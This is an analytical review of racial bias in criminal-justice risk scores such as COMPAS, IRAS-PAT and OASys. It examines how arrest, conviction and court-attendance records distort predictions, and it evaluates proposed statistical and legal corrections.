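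Detention before trial adds pressure to plead guilty. A prosecutor may offer someone in jail a deal that ends the case that day, with the time already served as the sentence. A defendant at home has less reason to accept. The IRAS-PAT counts jail time before trial once a judge credits it towards a sentence, so a high score that leads to detention can help to raise the defendant's score in a later case.

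Studies of what happens after arrest find racial differences in both directions. *Perpetuating Disadvantage*, Houlihan's 2024 University of Maryland dissertation, cites three studies in which Black defendants were more likely to have their cases dismissed, perhaps because prosecutors were discarding weak arrests. Other studies found that defendants of colour got fewer charge reductions, smaller sentence discounts and more plea deals that included jail or prison. A 2014 study by Kutateladze and colleagues found both more dismissals and more of these plea deals, so the two effects in the invented example can occur together.

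*Criminalizing Race* (Berdejó, 2018) examined the stage between the first charge and conviction, using 30,807 Wisconsin cases from a seven-year period. The Marshall Project's *When Race Tips the Scales in Plea Bargaining* (2017) describes the data as statewide, but Oliver's *Racial Disparities in Plea Bargaining in Dane County 2000-2006* (2017) places them only in Dane County. If the cases came from one county, they would be a much weaker guide to courts elsewhere.

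White defendants were 25% more likely than Black defendants to have their most serious charge dropped or reduced, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Research Finds Evidence of Racial Bias in Plea Deals*. Among people first charged with a felony, white defendants were about 15% more likely to be convicted of a misdemeanour instead. The gap was wider in misdemeanour cases, where white defendants were 74% more likely to have every charge that could bring imprisonment dropped, dismissed or reduced.

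How much that last figure affects people's records depends on how common the outcome was. If 10% of Black defendants ended up with no imprisonable charge, so did 17% of white defendants, and Black defendants were only about 9% more likely to have such a charge stand. If the share was 30% for Black defendants, it was 52% for white defendants, and Black defendants were 46% more likely to have such a charge stand.

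These results are compatible with the studies that found more dismissals for Black defendants. Someone whose most serious charge is dropped can still plead guilty to a lesser one, so a racial gap in charge reductions need not produce a gap in the number of convictions. The gap in charge reductions matters most for instruments that separate felonies from misdemeanours or count jail terms.

Among people with no criminal record, white defendants were still more than 25% more likely to have charges reduced. Berdejó concludes that prosecutors use race to judge who is likely to reoffend, but this is an interpretation, since the data covered case outcomes and not prosecutors' reasoning. If it is right, a prosecutor's prediction based partly on race helps produce a conviction, which a later risk assessment then counts as a fact about the defendant's conduct.

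Diversion can create a difference in conviction rates between groups even when staff treat every applicant alike. Suppose a programme that lets people avoid a conviction accepts only those with no previous arrest. In the earlier example where everyone committed four offences, 66% of the less policed group would qualify, but only 41% of the more policed group. Police also divert people informally before any charge, and Raphael and Rozo found that police in California did this less often for Black teenagers than for white teenagers.

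### Three kinds of record for the same young people

Houlihan also compared arrests, convictions and incarceration with the offenses people said they had committed. The data come from the first six rounds of the national survey that Brame and colleagues used, and cover 8,128 people aged about 12 to 23. Respondents also reported their own arrests, convictions and sentences.

The table gives odds ratios relative to white respondents, so 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare people of the same age and sex who reported similar delinquency, including assault, theft, drug use and drug selling. The last two also account for schooling, suspensions, friends' behaviour, prior record, location and family background. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

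| Reported since the last interview | Black, similar delinquency | Hispanic, similar delinquency | Black, all controls | Hispanic, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1.66* | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Conviction | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.79* | 0.82 |
| Incarceration | 2.27* | 1.55* | 1.26 | 1.29 |

At similar levels of reported delinquency, Black respondents had higher odds of arrest and incarceration than white respondents, but not clearly higher odds of conviction. Over all six rounds, their arrest rate was 1.57 times the white rate, their conviction rate 1.04 times and their incarceration rate 1.63 times. These ratios suggest that Black respondents had about a third fewer convictions per arrest than white respondents (1.04 / 1.57 ≈ 0.66).

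The drop in the ratio from arrest to conviction is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.37 to 1.80 for the arrest ratio and 0.86 to 1.27 for the conviction ratio.

This is good evidence for preferring convictions to arrests as a predictor. In this cohort, Black and white people with the same reported offending had about the same number of convictions. But this balance seems to depend on extra dismissals offsetting extra arrests. If a court dismissed cases at equal rates, the disparity in arrests would carry over into convictions. The results also suggest that an instrument loses the advantage of using convictions if it counts incarcerations.

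With all the controls included, the gaps in arrest and incarceration are no longer significant, and Black respondents have 21% lower odds of conviction. Houlihan reasonably argues that this doesn't show criminal records are unbiased, because neither a school suspension nor an absent parent is legal grounds for arrest. But suspensions may also be a proxy for offending that the survey missed, since it didn't ask about robbery, shootings or sex offences. If Black respondents committed more of these offences, the comparisons based on reported delinquency alone overstate unequal treatment, particularly for incarceration.

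Incarceration was also rare, appearing in about 1% of the yearly records, so the estimates for it are imprecise. The survey probably undercounts arrests and convictions, because people who missed interviews tended to have more of both.

### Reconviction scores in England and Wales

Changing the outcome from rearrest to reconviction can change whether an instrument looks fair. Suppose 30% of people with a given score are rearrested in each of two groups, so the score is calibrated. If 70% of the first group's arrests and 60% of the second's end in conviction, then 21% of the first group and 18% of the second are reconvicted, and the same score now overstates the second group's risk relative to the first. Similarly, among defendants COMPAS had rated low risk, there was a racial gap in rearrest but no detectable gap in returns to custody.

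A large test of scores built on proven offences comes from England and Wales, where prison and probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). The UK government's *Research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System* collects official studies of OASys completed between 2009 and 2013. In one of them, the National Offender Management Service (NOMS) tested two scores on 92,514 cases in which people began a community sentence or left custody between 2004 and 2006. One score predicts violent reoffending, and the other, which builds on OGRS, predicts non-violent reoffending. NOMS counted an offence if the person committed it within two years and the authorities brought it to justice within a further year.

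| Group | Non-violent: predicted | Actual | AUC | Violent: predicted | Actual | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44.1% | 41.5% | 0.80 | 30.6% | 29.5% | 0.74 |
| Black | 40.6% | 42.8% | 0.74 | 26.7% | 27.0% | 0.71 |
| Asian | 32.8% | 36.2% | 0.77 | 22.0% | 21.5% | 0.72 |
| Mixed | 47.9% | 47.6% | 0.74 | 32.5% | 32.1% | 0.71 |

The non-violent score overpredicted proven reoffending by white people and underpredicted it for Black and Asian people. For Black people, the underprediction was mostly at low scores. Black people who scored 20 out of 100 had 1.69 times the odds of a proven non-violent reoffence compared with white people who had the same score, but at a score of 60 the ratio was only 1.09. The score therefore distinguished low-risk from high-risk people less well among Black people than among white people, even after NOMS adjusted for the different spread of scores in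 each group.

NOMS offered several possible explanations. Some ethnic minority groups may really have reoffended more than white people with the same risk factors, or cautious probation staff may have rated their problems too leniently. The justice system may also have prosecuted them more readily. If it did, part of the apparent underprediction is label bias, and the score may have matched actual conduct more closely than it matched the official record. NOMS could not test these explanations with its data, so using proven offences left it with the same uncertainty that surrounds rearrest in the United States.

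The choice of measure also affects comparisons in national figures. In the year ending March 2018, Black offenders in England and Wales had the highest proven reoffending rate, at 32.7% against 30.6% for white offenders, but white offenders had the most reoffences per person, according to the UK government's *Reoffending*. By the year ending March 2022, the rate was lower for Black offenders (25.9%) than for white offenders (26.6%), according to later UK government figures. These figures don't account for age or past record. Among children, the Youth Justice Board's *Understanding ethnic disparity in reoffending rates in the youth justice system* (2023) found higher reoffending among Black and Mixed heritage children than among white children, even after accounting for offence type and local deprivation.

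### Missed court dates

Failure to appear avoids the problem of undetected offences because the court lists each hearing and can see who came. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue that studies deserve more confidence when they measure an outcome that doesn't depend on police resources, such as failure to appear. Indiana's results give this argument mixed support. The IRAS-PAT's racial gap in accuracy was smaller for missed court dates than for arrests in the 2022 report but larger in the 2020 report.

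The review puts failure to comply with parole conditions in the same category. That is harder to defend, because somebody has to notice the breach and decide to act on it, so the outcome depends on supervision much as an arrest depends on patrols. In England and Wales, officials can recall people to prison after releasing them on licence. ADR UK's *Ethnic disparities in recall on licence* (2026) found recall more likely for white groups and for people of mixed white and Black heritage than for other ethnic groups. That pattern could reflect differences in conduct, supervision or both.

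Missed court dates also depend on exposure, since defendants with more hearings have more chances to miss one. If a defendant has a 5% chance of missing any one hearing, the chance of missing at least one is 14% over three hearings and 34% over eight. Someone with more charges or a slower case is therefore more likely to miss a hearing, even if equally reliable. Judges also have some discretion over what is recorded. If a defendant arrives at noon, one judge may issue a warrant while another reschedules. The IRAS-PAT counts warrants, so it treats those two defendants differently.

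Defendants miss court for different reasons. Some leave the state, while others miss a hearing because the bus didn't come, an employer refused to change a shift, or the notice went to an old address. Suppose 5% of defendants in each of two groups deliberately flee, while practical obstacles keep another 5% of one group and 12% of the other from court. The groups then miss court at rates of 10% and 17%. Those rates are correct for missed hearings, but using them to measure flight introduces label bias, even though police had nothing to do with it. A judge who relied on them to prevent flight would overestimate the second group's risk. Detention is also a poor remedy for people who needed bus fare or a reminder.

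In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, Black defendants missed court slightly more often than otherwise similar white defendants. Unequal obstacles to attending could explain the difference, but the data don't show the reason.

The number of past failures to appear depends more on policing than failure to appear in the current case does, because a person can miss court only after an arrest or a summons. Suppose there is a 15% chance of one missed date in every case. People with two earlier cases will average 0.3 past failures, and people with four will average 0.6. If heavier policing produced the two extra cases, the average doubles without any difference in offending or in how reliably people attend court. Some of the racial gap in past failures in New York may therefore come from the number of cases rather than from how often people missed court in each one. An instrument could reduce this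 distortion by scoring the share of past hearings a person missed, though that share would be unreliable for people with only one or two hearings.

Missed court dates also can't replace reoffending as a measure when a judge is worried about public safety, since someone can attend every hearing and commit burglaries in between. They are better suited to predicting who will return to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases and measured failures mainly as missed court dates. In simulations, the algorithm could cut failures by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. The study compared the algorithm with judges' own decisions, so it doesn't show whether an algorithm trained on rearrests would produce larger or smaller disparities.

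## What changes when predictors, outcomes or the model are corrected?

The simplest correction is to delete a predictor that critics object to, as the US Justice Department did when it removed age at first arrest from PATTERN. Deletion rarely removes everything the predictor contributed, because designers then re-estimate the weights, and correlated predictors supply part of the same contribution.

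### Deleting neighbourhood or prior record

In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) measured what two kinds of information add to COMPAS. The study covered 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, Jabri used regression to reconstruct the scores from each man's age, charge, juvenile record, number of priors and neighbourhood. The neighbourhood measures were racial make-up, poverty, education and the share of adults in the labour force.

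Black men's average score was 0.69 standard deviations above white men's. The table shows how much of that gap each kind of information accounts for and how well a separate model predicted rearrest without that information. The fit measure is a pseudo R-squared, which is 0 when the predictors add nothing.

| Information removed | Share of the Black-white score gap | Fit of the rearrest model without it |
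|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.097 |
| Neighbourhood | 21% | 0.094 |
| Number of priors | about 29% | 0.054 |

The 29% is the weight on each prior (0.092) times the difference in average priors (4.36 for Black men and 2.22 for white men), divided by the gap. Priors and neighbourhood contribute similar amounts to the gap, but removing priors reduces the model's fit by about 40%, while removing neighbourhood reduces it by almost nothing.

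Jabri then subtracted the estimated contribution of neighbourhood from each man's COMPAS score and flagged about as many men as before.

| | COMPAS | Neighbourhood removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, everyone | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct predictions, Black men | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct predictions, white men | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |

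The gap in false positive rates shrank from 29 points to 20, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. More than half of the narrowing came from wrongly flagging more white men, so the correction mostly redistributed false positives. Neighbourhood may also stand in for factors that COMPAS includes but Jabri had no data on, such as drug use or friends' offending. If so, deleting addresses from an instrument would narrow the gap by less than these figures suggest.

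Priors are harder to remove because the model shifts weight to variables correlated with them. When Jabri reconstructed the COMPAS scores without priors, the weight on the share of Black residents in a man's neighbourhood rose from 0.12 to 0.30, and the weight on each juvenile felony rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The new weights imply that neighbourhood would account for 38% of the score gap instead of 21%. Neighbourhood would therefore restore more than half of what priors had contributed to the gap. An instrument without neighbourhood data would avoid that substitution, but it would still have juvenile records and other facts correlated with priors.

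The loss of fit means that the model predicts rearrest less accurately. Some of the predictive value of priors may come from people living under the same policing before and after their release. If so, deleting priors would reduce accuracy less for predictions of offending than for predictions of rearrest. Jabri's data can't show how much less, because the analysis assumes that an offence is equally likely to lead to arrest in every racial group.

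### Averaging race out of the weights

Yang and Dobbie propose keeping the predictors and correcting their weights. They distinguish the direct effect of race, which occurs when race is an input to the score, from the proxy effect, which is the extra weight another predictor gets because it is correlated with race. Leaving race out of the model removes the direct effect but allows the proxy effect. Removing every predictor correlated with race would prevent both, but few predictors would be left because nearly all are correlated with race.

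Their first method has two steps. The designer estimates the weights with race in the model, so that each predictor gets only the weight it earns among people of the same race. The designer then calculates everyone's score as if they had the same, average value for race. In the earlier notation:

score = a + bX + c × (share of Black defendants in the data)

The last term is the same for everyone, so two people with the same record get the same score.

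In the imaginary example with 100 defendants, half of them Black, this gives the following predicted chances of missing court:

| | Race left out | Race averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 11% | 20% |
| Record | 82% | 74% |
| Gap between average Black and white scores | 35 points | 27 points |

The main objection to this correction is that it can make the predictions less accurate. In the example, 80% of Black defendants miss court. The race-blind model predicts 68% for them on average, and the corrected model predicts 64%. Someone who wants the best forecast of missed court dates would consider the corrected model worse, while someone who thinks a defendant's score shouldn't rise because of circumstances common in their racial group would accept the loss of accuracy.

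The second method estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. This keeps any label bias in Black defendants' rearrests from influencing the weights. However, it assumes that a prior arrest means the same thing for Black and white defendants, an assumption that studies of self-reported offending call into question.

Yang and Dobbie report that both methods substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained in New York City, compared with commonly used algorithms. This is somewhat surprising, because leaving race out barely changed their weights for predicting failure to appear. The size of the reduction probably depends on the outcome and the comparison algorithm.

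Neither method corrects the records. In the earlier example where everyone commits four offences, the more heavily policed group would still have 25 more people in every hundred with a point for any prior arrest.

### Is it legal to use race in a correction?

Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, so the government must have a compelling reason and a narrowly designed policy. Yang and Dobbie argue that their methods respect the clause because a defendant's own race never changes their score. But the designer needs data on race to calculate the weights. A court could regard this use of race as a racial classification, or object that the designer chose the weights to change racial outcomes.

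The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using race to decide which other facts an algorithm includes is not necessarily treating people differently by race. Giving people with the same record different scores or cut-offs because of their race is harder to defend. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* quotes Stanford researchers who said that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate "the fundamental tenet of equal treatment". According to the article, it is an open question whether the Constitution allows treating people differently by race to equalise errors.

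In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case did not concern risk scores, but it weakens the legal basis for proposals such as *Reprogramming Fairness*, a 2020 law note that modelled a race-conscious sentencing algorithm on affirmative action in universities.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that corrections to algorithms can still be lawful because such corrections avoid classifying individuals and remove an inequality that the algorithm itself adds. Their argument relies heavily on Hellman's article, which predates the 2023 ruling. They are arguing for what courts should decide, so designers can't yet treat their position as settled law.

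A designer who ignores race and leaves a racial gap uncorrected takes less legal risk than one who uses race to narrow it, even if the second designer's instrument treats people with the same record identically. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that a racially unequal effect doesn't violate the Equal Protection Clause unless there was also a discriminatory purpose. Some statutes do forbid unjustified unequal effects, but mainly in areas such as employment, housing and lending.

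### Modelling the offences nobody recorded

The corrections described so far keep rearrest as the outcome. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) instead treats offending as an unknown quantity and estimates it. A Bayesian model combines data with the analyst's prior beliefs, expressed as probability distributions. The paper's model is hierarchical because it has layers, in which neighbourhood affects offending and both affect arrests.

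They tried this on the simulated neighbourhoods that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had used to show how an extra predictor can make a score worse. In those simulations, β is the link between neighbourhood and offending, γ is the effect of offending on arrests, and α is the effect of neighbourhood policing on arrests. Arrest data alone can't determine all three, so the analyst needs fairly precise beliefs about β, γ and how much offending varies between people to estimate the rest from the data.

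When Mikhaeil and colleagues centred their model's priors on the true values of β and γ, it predicted offending better than regressions with or without neighbourhood as a predictor, and almost as well as a model trained on offending itself. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, whereas both regressions systematically overpredicted or underpredicted offending in heavily policed areas.

The model needed neighbourhood data to achieve this. Without those data, its errors were again related to neighbourhood, so deleting a suspect predictor can make this kind of correction harder.

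These results apply when the analyst already knows roughly how arrests relate to offending. In further tests, a wrong value for β or γ made the predictions less accurate, and a wrong β also brought back the systematic errors by neighbourhood. The simulations have no race variable, so they don't measure the effect on racial score gaps.

To see how much depends on the assumptions, suppose 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B are rearrested, 25% of Group A's offences lead to arrest, nobody is wrongly arrested, and nobody commits more than one offence.

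| Assumed chance that an offence in Group B leads to arrest | Reoffending in Group A | Reoffending in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |

Every row fits the same arrest records. A Bayesian analyst who is unsure of the arrest rate can enter a range for it, and the model will give a correspondingly wide range for reoffending. That range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would, but it may be too wide for a judge to tell which group has the higher risk.

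Evidence from the United States does not support using one rate for all offenses when correcting a model for racial differences in arrests. The difference is large for marijuana possession but small for serious violence, where even its direction is uncertain. A correction that suits drug arrests could therefore make predictions of violence worse.

Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied their approach to diabetes, using diagnoses to predict who had the disease. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Using these estimates, the model predicted diabetes more accurately than ordinary regressions did. Researchers could check the predictions against blood tests, which detect diabetes even in people without a diagnosis. No comparable test shows who has committed a crime, and Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge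 that knowing enough about arrests may be unrealistic.

### Forcing the results to be more equal

Designers can also limit how much a model's results differ between groups. Demographic parity requires the model to rate the same share of each group high risk. Equalised odds requires the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in each group. Such limits usually reduce accuracy in predicting rearrest, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that predictions of reoffending need not become less accurate, because rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending.

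Researchers estimated bias in 60,789 COMPAS scores from Broward County. After matching or weighting people to make the groups comparable, they found that Black people scored 12 to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. Most estimates for Hispanic people were between 5 and 10%, though one was 20%. The researchers concluded that race causes higher scores.

The article says the comparison accounts for criminal history, but the variables it lists, which include age, sex, marital status, and legal and custody status, contain no measure of it. In Jabri's data from the same county, Black men had about twice as many priors as white men, which could explain much of the difference. The 12 to 19% is therefore better read as a score gap between people who are alike in age, sex and a few other respects, and it doesn't show how much of the gap is error.

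Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that algorithms amplify the bias in their data. COMPAS had rated Black people high risk 2.1 times as often as others, and a model they trained on those ratings did so 2.7 times as often. But this comparison starts from COMPAS's ratings, so it can't show that COMPAS amplified a bias in arrest records.

Yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate group differences even when the data are sound. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are rated high risk, and a model predicts the rating from group membership alone. It is most accurate when it predicts "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second.

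To measure what is lost by requiring fairness, the article compares standard models with constrained ones, using follow-up data on rearrest for 621 Black people and 623 others. Its results confusingly label a low-risk rating "positive". With the labels read that way, 42% of the Black people and 29% of the others were rearrested, which is close to Jabri's figures.

| Model | Group | Rated high risk | Rearrested but rated low | Not rearrested but rated high | Correct |
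|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Black | 218 | 107 | 63 | 73% |
| Demographic parity | Black | 14 | 250 | 2 | 59% |
| Standard | Others | 82 | 124 | 27 | 76% |
| Demographic parity | Others | 9 | 171 | 1 | 72% |

The parity model treats the groups alike by rating almost everyone low risk. It correctly classified 66% of the 1,244 people, compared with 74% for the standard model. Rating everyone low risk would have correctly classified 65%. A fairer test of parity would keep the number of high-risk ratings the same and change only who receives them.

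Counting undetected crime would not make the parity model as accurate as the standard model, which made 103 more correct predictions. If some people without a new arrest had reoffended, the parity model would usually be wrong about them, because it rated all but three of the people without a new arrest low risk. Even if those three had all reoffended and the standard model had rated them low risk, the parity model would gain three correct predictions and the standard model would lose three, narrowing the gap by only six.

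Wrongful arrests could close the gap, but only if at least 52 of the 441 rearrested people were innocent and had been rated high risk only by the standard model. Bias in arrest data therefore supports the claim only if correcting for it would remove the constrained model's errors, and correcting for undetected offending would mostly add to them.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have a better argument when they say that judges should care about violent crime, not any new arrest. Many of the people the parity model "missed" may have been arrested for something minor, so it could well predict violence more accurately than the standard model does. But violence is uncommon enough that rating everyone low risk would also be accurate, so high accuracy would be weak evidence that the model can identify the few people who are dangerous.

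Equalised odds gave more encouraging results. Accuracy was almost unchanged, falling from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black people and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. The gap in false positive rates fell from 17 percentage points to 5, although the gap in miss rates only fell from 26 to 21. Again, the constrained model rated far fewer people high risk. It wrongly flagged 39 people, down from 141, but missed 261 people who were rearrested, up from 151. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention against crimes that detention might have prevented.

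The broader claim that fairness need not reduce accuracy is still plausible. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite computer scientists who argue that several models can often predict an outcome about equally well while treating groups differently. Jabri's result is consistent with this argument, since removing neighbourhood narrowed the gap in false positives and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. This is a reason to look for such models, but it doesn't mean that a constraint chosen in advance will have little effect on accuracy.

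### Does the problem lie in prediction itself?

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that all of these technical corrections fail to address the source of the inequality. Prediction assumes that past patterns will continue. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of future arrest will be higher for Black people, whichever inputs the designer uses. Removing inputs can eliminate the gap only by making the forecast less accurate.

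Mayson makes a similar argument against equalising the results. If arrests misrepresent offending, a designer would need the true rates of offending to correct the data, and those are usually unknown. Forcing equal results then produces a score that matches neither the arrest data nor any known rate of offending. Mayson also argues that abandoning algorithms would not help, because judges predict from the same unequal past and do so less transparently. Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism* (2020), agree that trade-offs over fairness arise whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction.

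Mayson argues convincingly that we shouldn't expect an accurate forecast to be equal across groups when the event it predicts is not. But that doesn't make every part of a score gap necessary. In Jabri's study, neighbourhood variables widened the gap while adding almost nothing to the forecast, and the proxy effects that Yang and Dobbie describe come from how designers set the weights. Corrections can reduce those parts of the gap, even if a difference in recorded arrests remains.

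The lack of data on true offending is also an argument against making no correction, because an instrument trained on rearrest relies on the implicit assumption that arrests track offending equally well in every group. Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that ordinary regressions leave such assumptions unstated, while a measurement model at least lets people see and vary them. Not knowing the right correction is a reason to report how much the scores would change under several plausible ones.

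Mayson argues that courts should not predict "any arrest" just because it is easy to measure. If they can't measure the risk of serious crime without racial distortion, they should not use their estimates to justify detention or other coercion. If they can, they should respond to that risk with support whenever possible. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) similarly argues that the central ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, not simply its bias or accuracy.

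Using risk scores to offer support would make some errors much less harmful. A defendant wrongly rated likely to miss court loses little by getting a text reminder or bus fare, but may lose a job if a judge detains them. Biased scores could still send help to the wrong people, as happened with the health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. If support includes frequent drug tests or meetings with a probation officer, officials could also detect more violations, which would add to the records used in later assessments.
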